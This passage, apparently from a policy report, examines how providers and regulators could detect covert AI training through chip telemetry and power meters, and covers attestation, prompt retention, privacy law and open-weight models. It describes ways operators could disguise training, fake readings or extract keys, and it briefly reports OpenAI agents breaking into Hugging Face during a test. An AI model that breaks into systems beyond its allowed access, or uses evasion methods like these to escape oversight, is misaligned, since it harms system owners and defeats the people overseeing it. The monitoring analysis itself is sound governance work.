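Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the structural advantage. Their evidence supports this for the disguises they tried, particularly those spread over several chips, which the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of the time. But they wrote both the attacks and the defence, and used a standard software framework throughout. They acknowledge that an opponent who wrote custom low-level code might be better at evading detection.

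### Comparing a job with what the customer declared

A provider can also avoid having to recognize unfamiliar disguises by training its monitoring software only on permitted work. In a November 2026 study, Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 over 23.4 hours while it trained and ran a small language model of 168 million parameters. The monitoring software learned from recordings of declared work (processing prompts, generating answers and idling) and flagged anything that looked different.

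The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes of training in a day's recordings, including some that lasted only five seconds. The median delay was three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle. Less than half an hour was inference, so the true rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as six an hour. Kimpson also left out the disguise that had worked best in the two earlier studies.

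This method depends on a complete and honest reference recording. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever that work runs, so the mistake is obvious. Other faults give no warning. For example, if training runs during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and then raise no alarm at all. In one faulty setup, it missed all 188 episodes.

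An inspector can look for such faults by running a job known to be training. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of that job's windows, while a working one flagged them all. The test can miss faults that hide only the training that most resembles permitted work. The reference also has to cover several days, because a monitor using one recorded in about four minutes flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

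The approach would suit a facility that has promised to run a few known models. It would work much less well in a public cloud, where thousands of customers change their software whenever they like and each change could set off an alarm. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly during ordinary, undeclared non-AI work, and a higher score did not indicate that training was more likely. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

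### Who controls the sensor

If a cloud company suspects a customer, it can use the chip's counters, as long as it controls the operating system that reads them. Rahman and Tajdari assume it has this control in their cloud scenario, which is reasonable for a small customer renting part of a machine. But a large customer who rents whole machines may control the operating system, and large customers do most of the training that a threshold would cover.

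The counters are much weaker evidence when a regulator suspects the company that owns the chips. The owner could report false readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would then hold only with counters the owner can't alter, a signed channel to the regulator, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Engineers still have to develop these protections, which resemble the on-chip meters that O'Gara and colleagues describe.

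An auditor who uses their own probe doesn't have to rely on the owner's software for the reading. But the auditor needs physical access to the machine and probably a continuous presence on site, and the probe has to be protected from tampering. Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would take a lot of work, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a single meter on the electricity supply to a rack or a whole facility.

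*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) covers the harder case in which an outsider can trust neither the computer nor the GPU inside it. The outsider sends the GPU a fresh puzzle and times the answer, which arrives late if another job is using the chip. In the paper's tests on an older Nvidia T4, a small language model running alongside the puzzle caused a moderate delay, and a larger one caused a longer delay.

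A related test fills part of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requires a calculation that uses it. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job, reading it back takes longer. A constant stream of puzzles would use more of the power and computing that a customer is paying for.

These tests measure how busy a chip is but can't distinguish training from inference. They could help confirm that a chip is idle when its owner says it is. But the answers still come from the owner's hardware, and the study's fingerprinting method identifies the model of GPU, not the individual GPU.

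| Study | What takes the reading | Who controls it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | Whoever controls the machine's system software | The suspect can't alter the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's supply cable | Auditor | The auditor has lasting physical access |
| Kimpson | The same kind of probe, plus reference recordings | Auditor | The reference is complete and contains no training |
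| Monfared and colleagues | A clock timing the chip's answers | Outside challenger | The answers come from the chip under test |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the supply to a rack or facility | Inspector | Training's rhythm survives the path from chips to meter |

An ordinary cloud company could start using the method in the first row now, at least for customers who don't control the host machine. Nobody could responsibly use it to verify a treaty until the hardware protections exist. A regulator checking a developer that owns its chips, such as Google, would need one of the other methods or a new generation of chips.

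### From one machine to thousands

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp, like Kimpson, used a single chip. A frontier training run may use tens of thousands of chips across many machines, connected by networks that these experiments didn't include. No one tested Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, which leading developers use heavily.

Training may be easier to detect when it runs on more chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the power draw of one A100 by only about 0.4 per cent. Their model of a large cluster draws on published figures in which power falls by around 30 per cent whenever the chips stop computing to exchange results. Thousands of chips pausing at the same time should produce a strong signal.

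Companies treat power readings from real facilities as proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues had to test their method on simulated data. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and needed a meter that takes only two readings a second. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 per cent rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. To reduce these, they also combined the evidence over a whole day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. By that standard, the best disguise they found escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs. In a small real experiment, training with the same disguise took 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model.

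The simulation leaves out much of what happens in a working data centre. The meter detects a steady rhythm, but some lawful inference also has one, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. Small training jobs, if the law permits them, could set off the alarm too. Some sites install equipment to smooth their demand on the power grid, which can flatten the signal before it reaches the meter, so an inspector would need a meter closer to the chips.

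False alarms also add up across a large site. If 10,000 chips each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's single chip did, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 alarms an hour. Software could combine readings from chips working on the same job, which would help a lot if their errors were independent. But a change in the customer's software could also trigger false alarms on every chip at once. Tests on one machine can't show whether independent or simultaneous errors are more common.

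Measuring the amount of training is a separate problem, and it matters because most thresholds are in FLOP. A chip's power draw is roughly

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

A power meter shows only total energy use. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so the same energy use can correspond to very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a faster format.

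That bound assumes that every unknown favours the operator at once, so it probably overstates what a real operator could hide. Still, one deliberately deceptive schedule hid at least 41 per cent. With further restrictions, including letting inspectors repeat the declared work under conditions they had observed, the bound fell to 5.9 per cent. A power meter can therefore help enforce a FLOP limit, but it is too imprecise to do so alone.

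### Training runs that consist mostly of inference

Developers increasingly refine models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the model to favour what worked. Producing the attempts, called rollouts, is inference. In one test, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that rollouts took 49 per cent of each training step, and 58 per cent when the answers were longer. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts their share at 70 to 80 per cent of total time in typical jobs of this kind.

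Developers can update a model and produce its rollouts on different machines for ordinary engineering reasons. The cluster in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) had a small group of machines for updates and a larger group for rollouts. A provider that classified each machine separately would label every machine correctly, most of them as inference, and still underestimate the size of the training run.

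Lawmakers could count rollouts as training, but then a classifier that examines one chip at a time would not be enough. The provider would have to work out which machines belong to the same job, perhaps from the regular transfers of updated parameters from the small group to the large one. None of the classifiers described above attempts this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two become more alike.

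### What a classifier cannot reveal

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip was training a model. A hospital training a model to read X-rays could produce much the same power trace as a laboratory training one to design toxins. Retraining a model to speak better Welsh involves the same backward passes and parameter updates as retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The trace also doesn't prove that the job produced a new model. Kimpson included a run that discarded every update, and the monitor flagged the whole run.

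Inference can be dangerous too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, so a classifier would presumably have labeled the work on their chips as inference, and a rule aimed at training would have allowed it.

These classifiers also couldn't help a data centre apply the exemption for commercial recommender systems in the US export rule of November 2026. They sort jobs into training, inference and other work, and don't distinguish a shop's product recommender from a language model. A classifier's flag can still help the provider decide which customers to question, especially a customer who declared inference but appears to be training. To find out what the training is for, the provider has to ask the customer or read the customer's data.

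## How much privacy enforcement costs

Many rules about AI can be enforced without reading the customer's data, though reading it would often reveal what a training run is for. A data centre can apply the November export limit using a name and a chip count. How much privacy customers lose therefore depends mostly on which rule the provider has to apply.

Providers can hold four kinds of information about a customer, listed here from least to most intrusive:

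| Information | Rules it can support | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing records | Bans on listed customers, ownership checks, caps on chips or total computing | Owners' identities, spending, the size and timing of large projects |
| Chip telemetry | Different limits for training and inference, checks on a declared use | How a developer trains, and how efficiently |
| Request metadata | Rate limits, regional limits, tool permissions | Who uses a model, when, how much and with which tools |
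| Prompts and outputs | Bans on particular content, such as help with a biological weapon | Whatever users typed and the model answered |

Even the first row can be sensitive, because a rival who learned that a developer had doubled its rented chips in March could guess when its next model was due. The checks that Egan and Heim propose would also collect the home addresses and identity numbers of a company's owners, who may care more about keeping these private than any chip reading. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose the region where it stores their content, but not their account, billing or usage data.

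Telemetry mainly threatens trade secrets. According to O'Gara and colleagues, meter readings of a chip's memory traffic reflect the movement of a model's parameters and training batches, readings of traffic between chips show that a job is spread across several of them, and readings of traffic to the host computer can show when a developer saves a checkpoint. A competitor with all these readings could learn a good deal about a laboratory's methods. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that regulators could use detailed readings and a power to restrict chips to hinder legitimate work.

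Request metadata reveals information about individual people. A training run usually belongs to a company, but a query often comes from one person, so *Beyond Training* describes the privacy obstacles as greater for monitoring queries than training runs. Even without the text of the queries, an observer might infer from a sudden rise in a law firm's late-night usage that a deal was close.

### How long providers keep prompts

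OpenAI logs API use by default and keeps the logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses and metadata such as classifier results. Customers can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves their content out of these logs, or for Zero Data Retention, which also stops the main API services from storing responses for later use. Some features, including fine-tuning and stored conversations, are not eligible for Zero Data Retention.

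Google's terms depend more on the model, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Together with the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, they stood as follows in November 2026:

| Service | What the provider may keep | For how long | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default | Prompts, responses and metadata | Up to 30 days | Customers approved for zero retention or modified monitoring |
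| Google, standard models | Prompts behind suspicious activity that needs investigation | Up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement |
| Google Frontier Models | Prompts and responses, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days | No human review for customers with a master agreement |
| Other developers' advanced models on Google's cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects that the developer approves for zero retention |
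| Anthropic's Covered Models | All prompts and responses | At least 30 days | A temporary zero-retention option for eligible businesses |

Stronger models come with stricter logging. Google's standard tier stores logs the longest, but a customer who never arouses suspicion should have nothing in the log. If that customer switches to Claude Fable or GPT Astra on Google's cloud, Google stores every prompt and response. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must also agree to share this data with Anthropic. The "Google Frontier Models" tier has only one model, a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work.

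These terms change quickly. In May 2026 Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allowed storage for up to 60 days, twice the current limit. By August it stated that the enhanced logging applied regardless of customers' earlier choices.

Anthropic stores so much data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker can split a break-in into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't connect them. This is a good reason to keep data for a while, but who should hold it and who should read it are separate questions.

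A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force for months. It didn't affect API customers with zero retention, since OpenAI had no stored content of theirs to preserve.

### Monitoring that the provider's staff cannot read

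OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that look for patterns across requests without showing staff the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which keeps the content on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software examines related requests together and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any alert.

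Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, and automated systems search a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November.

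The two designs differ in who can act on an alert. OpenAI can suspend a customer based on the signal, though it can't read the evidence. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the customer receives the alert. This should work well if a thief has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model.

Both designs also give up some accuracy. In the invented example of staged review at a gateway, human reviewers cleared nearly all the false alarms that the larger model had kept. A provider whose staff can't read the text is left with the larger model's list, where only about one case in 13 is real. It can ask the customer to share the conversation, but a guilty customer will probably refuse, and an innocent one with secrets to protect may refuse too.

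OpenAI can still read content in the most serious cases. After written notice, it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a given model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read what its classifiers flag. US law also requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero retention. Narrow exceptions like these seem better than storing everyone's text, although OpenAI decides when the first one applies.

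The extra privacy goes mostly to large organisations. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers who store their own data pay their cloud company for storage and transfers. OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asking ChatGPT about an illness on a consumer plan therefore gets less protection than a bank using OpenAI's models.

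### What a provider may tell a government

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main limit on what providers may tell the government about their customers. It covers companies that offer communications, data storage or computer processing to the public, so it probably applies to most chip rental. These companies may not volunteer a customer's content or records to the government, with some exceptions, such as when the customer consents or an emergency threatens death or serious injury.

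The Act lets a provider give records, though not content, to anyone other than a government body. A cloud company could therefore tell a rival how many chips a customer rents, if antitrust law and its contracts allowed that, but usually couldn't volunteer the same number to the Commerce Department. To compel disclosure, investigators generally need a warrant for content, but a subpoena is enough for basic facts such as a name, an address and a means of payment.

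A scheme that relies on routine reports to the government needs either a statute that permits them (as the proposed Cloud Security Act would) or customers' consent. A provider could write that consent into its contracts, but if every large cloud company did so, customers would have little choice.

Under the US Constitution, Congress could probably require cloud companies to keep customer records, but giving officials unlimited access to those records would be much riskier legally. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first.

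The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, covers information about identifiable people, regardless of who receives it. It usually doesn't cover a company's chip count, but it does cover an owner's date of birth and the many prompts that mention somebody. The provider must have a legal ground for using personal data, collect only what it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs it.

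A legal duty is one such ground, but only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American rule doesn't qualify on its own. A cloud company in Frankfurt that checked customers for the US government would need another ground, such as its own legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The GDPR also restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities.

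Keeping only metadata doesn't always satisfy European courts. A 2006 EU directive made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations, but not the content of the calls, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive, partly because such records can support very precise conclusions about people's private lives. A law that made every gateway keep metadata on every user would probably face the same challenge.

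Some customers also have professional duties of secrecy. American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. In Germany, it can be a crime for lawyers and doctors to reveal a client's or patient's secrets, although since 2017 they have been able to use outside service providers that they bind to secrecy. Such rules make it important to know who could open a log, though they don't forbid all logging. Many of Anthropic's customers wanted their own staff to review alerts because rules limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports.

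Trade secrets are similarly fragile, because American and EU law protect them only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. If a cloud provider keeps a log, a confidentiality clause in the contract is probably enough, but some companies don't want to depend on it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that several firms have limited their use of advanced AI models because they fear for customers' intellectual property.

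### Whether checks on cloud customers break privacy law

Critics of know-your-customer checks argue that they would force cloud companies to collect identity documents on a scale that privacy law forbids. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the broader objection that governing AI through cloud services and other points beyond the model faces prohibitive legal and practical barriers. They concede that some barriers may prove insurmountable, but argue that governments should examine these options soon because models now gain so much ability after training, for example from extra computing at inference. This argument is a reason to look for a lawful scheme, but it wouldn't persuade a privacy regulator that a particular scheme is lawful.

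European banks can verify their customers and those customers' owners without breaching the GDPR because EU law against money laundering requires it. An EU statute requiring cloud companies to verify large compute customers could provide the same legal basis. Checking only the largest customers, as Heim and colleagues prefer, would also fit the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary.

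Without such a statute, a cloud company would have trouble even finding out who owns its customers. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Banks can still consult the registers for their legally required checks, but a cloud company has no such duty and would have to show a legitimate interest.

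The objection is therefore strong against the unfinished US rule on identifying every foreign cloud customer, but much weaker against checks on a few very large customers under the law of the country where they operate.

### When a log without text reveals the text

Supporters of monitoring often assume that a record without text is private. Mixture-of-experts models, a common type of language model, are a good test of this assumption. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Beyond Training* proposes logging which experts a request activates, because the pattern could show whether the model was writing code, recalling facts or reasoning at length. It rates this as near-term because the model already produces the information internally, although no major provider reveals it.

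Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that such a log can give away the words themselves. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 24 layers. At each layer the router picks four of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations, or about 15.1 bits of information. Over all the layers, one token's record could hold at most

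24 × log<sub>2</sub>(35,960) ≈ 363 bits.

Some combinations are much more common than others, and the measured figures for the individual layers added up to 206 bits. The true total is lower still, because layers repeat some of each other's information. But identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only log<sub>2</sub>(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits, so the record could easily contain enough information to do so.

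To test whether the routing reveals the text, Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, in passages of 32 tokens, and recorded the routing. They then trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the routing. On 10 million tokens not used in training, this network recovered 91.2 per cent exactly, or about 29 tokens in each passage. A simpler network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1 per cent. Adding random errors to the records made recovery less accurate but didn't prevent it.

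The result comes from tests on short passages and one model, using routing records from every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test whether a network trained on one model's records could decode another's. A regulator or cloud company monitoring a model probably wouldn't need that, because it could create training examples by sending the model known text and recording the routing.

Nuriyev and Kulp advise operators to protect routing records as carefully as the text. The log in *Beyond Training* therefore belongs in the table's last row, with prompts and outputs, rather than with the metadata. This changes little for a developer that already stores the prompts, but it matters a great deal if the developer sends the log to a regulator, or to a cloud company that isn't supposed to read the prompts. Hourly totals for each expert across many users should reveal much less, because they lose the order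 of the tokens, but Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test this.

Detailed telemetry may also expose private information. Nuriyev and Kulp cite earlier research that inferred which experts were active from a GPU's performance counters, and they think power readings could plausibly reveal this too. Readings taken once a second are probably too coarse to do so, since a busy chip can process thousands of tokens in that time. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, which measures electrical current much more often, is more worrying, although an inspector could use a slower one and lose little accuracy.

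### Confidential computing and its price

Confidential computing hides a job from the cloud company that runs it. The hardware keeps the customer's data inside a protected area and encrypts it before it leaves, so the operator's staff and system software can access only encrypted data. Before sending anything, the customer asks for an attestation. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code is altered, and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. If the hash matches that of the code the customer expected, the customer sends the key that unlocks the data.

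Protecting privacy need not slow a model much. Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. The delay came mainly from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and it nearly disappeared for larger models. Training a frontier model this way is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data securely. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs using several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

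Customers also have few ways to buy confidential computing for AI services. *Beyond Training* found in 2026 that none of the four providers it studied offered the technology through their model APIs, although Google rented out confidential machines and Nvidia supported confidential computing on the H100 and B200. The paper attributes this to the companies' product decisions rather than a lack of technology.

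The security of confidential computing also depends on who the adversary is. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection to a server's memory using less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted secret keys, including some that Intel processors use to sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud company has. Confidential computing therefore protects customers better against a curious employee or another tenant than against a determined data center owner, who could also use stolen keys to forge attestations for a regulator.

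### Proofs and sampled records

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. A provider could prove, for example, that an approved model produced a given answer without revealing the model's parameters or the user's prompt. The guarantee comes from mathematics rather than the chip, so tapping the server's memory wouldn't help anyone forge a proof.

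Enforcing policy privately takes a lot of extra computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a machine could prove 96 runs a day, while a busy service answers millions of requests. *Beyond Training* concluded in September 2026 that proofs for frontier models still cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use. A regulator might use proofs to check a few small models, but they are too slow for a gateway to use on every request.

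Random sampling is much cheaper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering and leaving a data centre. The auditor receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. The auditor then picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it and repeats the computation without showing the auditor the text.

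If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing the operator, however much traffic the site handles. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The operator also has to store all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires, and inspectors must make sure that no cable or radio bypasses the device. The checks happen after the event, so they can deter cheating and support a treaty but can't stop a request in real time.

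### Checking a job that the cloud cannot read

Confidential computing protects a customer's secrets from the provider, but it also prevents the provider from inspecting a job to enforce rules against prohibited content. Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters in this mode so that no one can infer secrets from them. The provider can still count chips and check identities.

The parties could resolve this by running the inspection inside the protected area. Suppose a drug company wants to train a biology model on secret data, and the law forbids training on a list of dangerous genetic sequences. The check could work like this:

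1. A regulator approves a program that compares training data with the list, and publishes the program's hash.
2. The provider starts a protected machine on which all data must pass through this program before training.
3. The hardware signs an attestation of what it has loaded.
4. The drug company and the provider each confirm that the approved check is there and that nothing can bypass it.
5. The drug company sends its encrypted data and the key directly to the protected machine.
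6. The program reads the data and gives the provider a signed answer, either "pass" or "fail".
7. The provider releases the rest of the chips only after a pass.

The provider learns one fact about the data without reading the data. The same method could support rules about quantity. For example, the sealed second processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could certify that training a model took fewer than a set number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. A gateway could also use the method to attest that an approved classifier screens every prompt to a hidden model.

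Attestation proves that the approved check ran, but not that the check is effective. The drug company could disguise a forbidden sequence with a simple code and have its training program decode it after the check. To prevent this, the check would have to examine the training program too, or read the data as it reaches the model.

The parties would also have to decide who may read the check's code. Customers need some assurance that it isn't copying their secrets, but anyone with the code can test ways to evade the check until one works. Independent reviewers could inspect the code in confidence and vouch for its hash, if both the customer and the regulator trusted them. Restricting the check's output to pass or fail also limits how much it could leak if it were designed to steal data, though a provider that could run new checks on the same data could gradually learn more.

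Software updates and appeals would make such a system awkward to run. Every update changes the hash, so reviewers would have to approve the program again. A customer who fails the check by mistake may have to show somebody the secret data to win an appeal. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists both problems among the unsolved challenges of these designs.

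Some customers would rather not depend on a provider's privacy promises. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies are looking to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data.

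## Whether restricted activity moves to places without a gate

Companies that download an open model to protect their data also bypass every check that a model provider runs. Critics of access-layer enforcement object more generally that a chokepoint restricts only the activity that has to pass through it. If enough AI work can happen elsewhere, they argue, the checks burden honest customers and miss the people lawmakers meant to restrict.

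Some activity already takes place outside the access layer, and researchers can measure roughly how much. It is harder to tell whether stricter rules push more activity out, because customers also leave to save money. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model was only slightly behind the leading closed model and cost 60 per cent as much. Customers who move to open models after a new restriction might therefore be moving mainly because of price.

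### Open-weight models on private hardware

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model without an account, a quota or a gateway. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fit in the memory of a single server with eight B200 chips. The US export rule of November 2026 has a threshold of about 333 of those chips.

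How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The usual measure is the lag, or the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI each calculated it from an index of general ability, while Mozilla compared the length of the tasks models can finish. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the lag for cybersecurity.

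| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | Best available | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
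| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these figures probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven.

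Open models also tend to refuse fewer requests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Anyone who has the model's parameters can remove the remaining safeguards.

Much open-weight use still passes through a provider. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A law could require hosts like Fireworks to screen requests, as it could require OpenAI to. Screening would stop people who lack the chips or the skill to run a model themselves. It wouldn't stop people who have both, and there are no usage figures for private use from which to estimate their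 number.

Governments have so far left this gap open. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk don't appear to cover open ones. A ban would have hurt defenders, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. It also couldn't recall the copies people already have or bind developers in China, where the best open models come from.

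### Developers that check themselves

No cloud company can refuse chips to a developer that owns them, so any outside limit has to come from the law. This gap covers less than the 71 per cent of AI computing power held by the five largest owners, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent much of their capacity to others.

No outside gateway handles requests to a model that stays inside the company that built it. If the company rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the cloud provider can at least count the chips. If the company owns them, outsiders may not know that the model exists. The lag figures don't cover such models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate the size of this gap from public data, but it has already mattered in the Hugging Face break-in.

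The law on internal use is unsettled too. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a release in Europe, but *Beyond Training* cites an analysis by Pistillo concluding that the Act covers AI systems that companies deploy internally, with only narrow exceptions. No one has worked out in detail how regulators would apply the Act to a model used by its developer's own staff.

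### Chips in other countries

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to sort the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips by owner. They trace 15.7 million to particular companies and attribute 1.12 million, or about 5.5 per cent of the total, to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

China's share, which no American cloud company controls, looks small, but Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that the best American model had reached only about three months earlier. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, a practice the November export rule now restricts, so their models' performance doesn't show what they could do with domestic chips alone.

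Strict checks on renting could widen this gap by persuading foreign customers to buy chips instead. The government would then be able to exercise control only once, at the sale, rather than every day, because an exporter can't take back a chip it has sold. Checks on renters therefore work best alongside equally strict checks on buyers.

### What training thresholds miss

Activity can also escape a rule without moving if the rule measures the wrong thing. Sara Hooker made this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because developers keep getting more out of the same compute and can improve a model after training.

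Epoch AI's estimates for later models bear this out:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |

The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP covers GPT-4, which is obsolete, but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its compute and Grok 4 with about an eighty-sixth. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to judge each case individually.

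Better training methods explain part of the change. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2023 would need only

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

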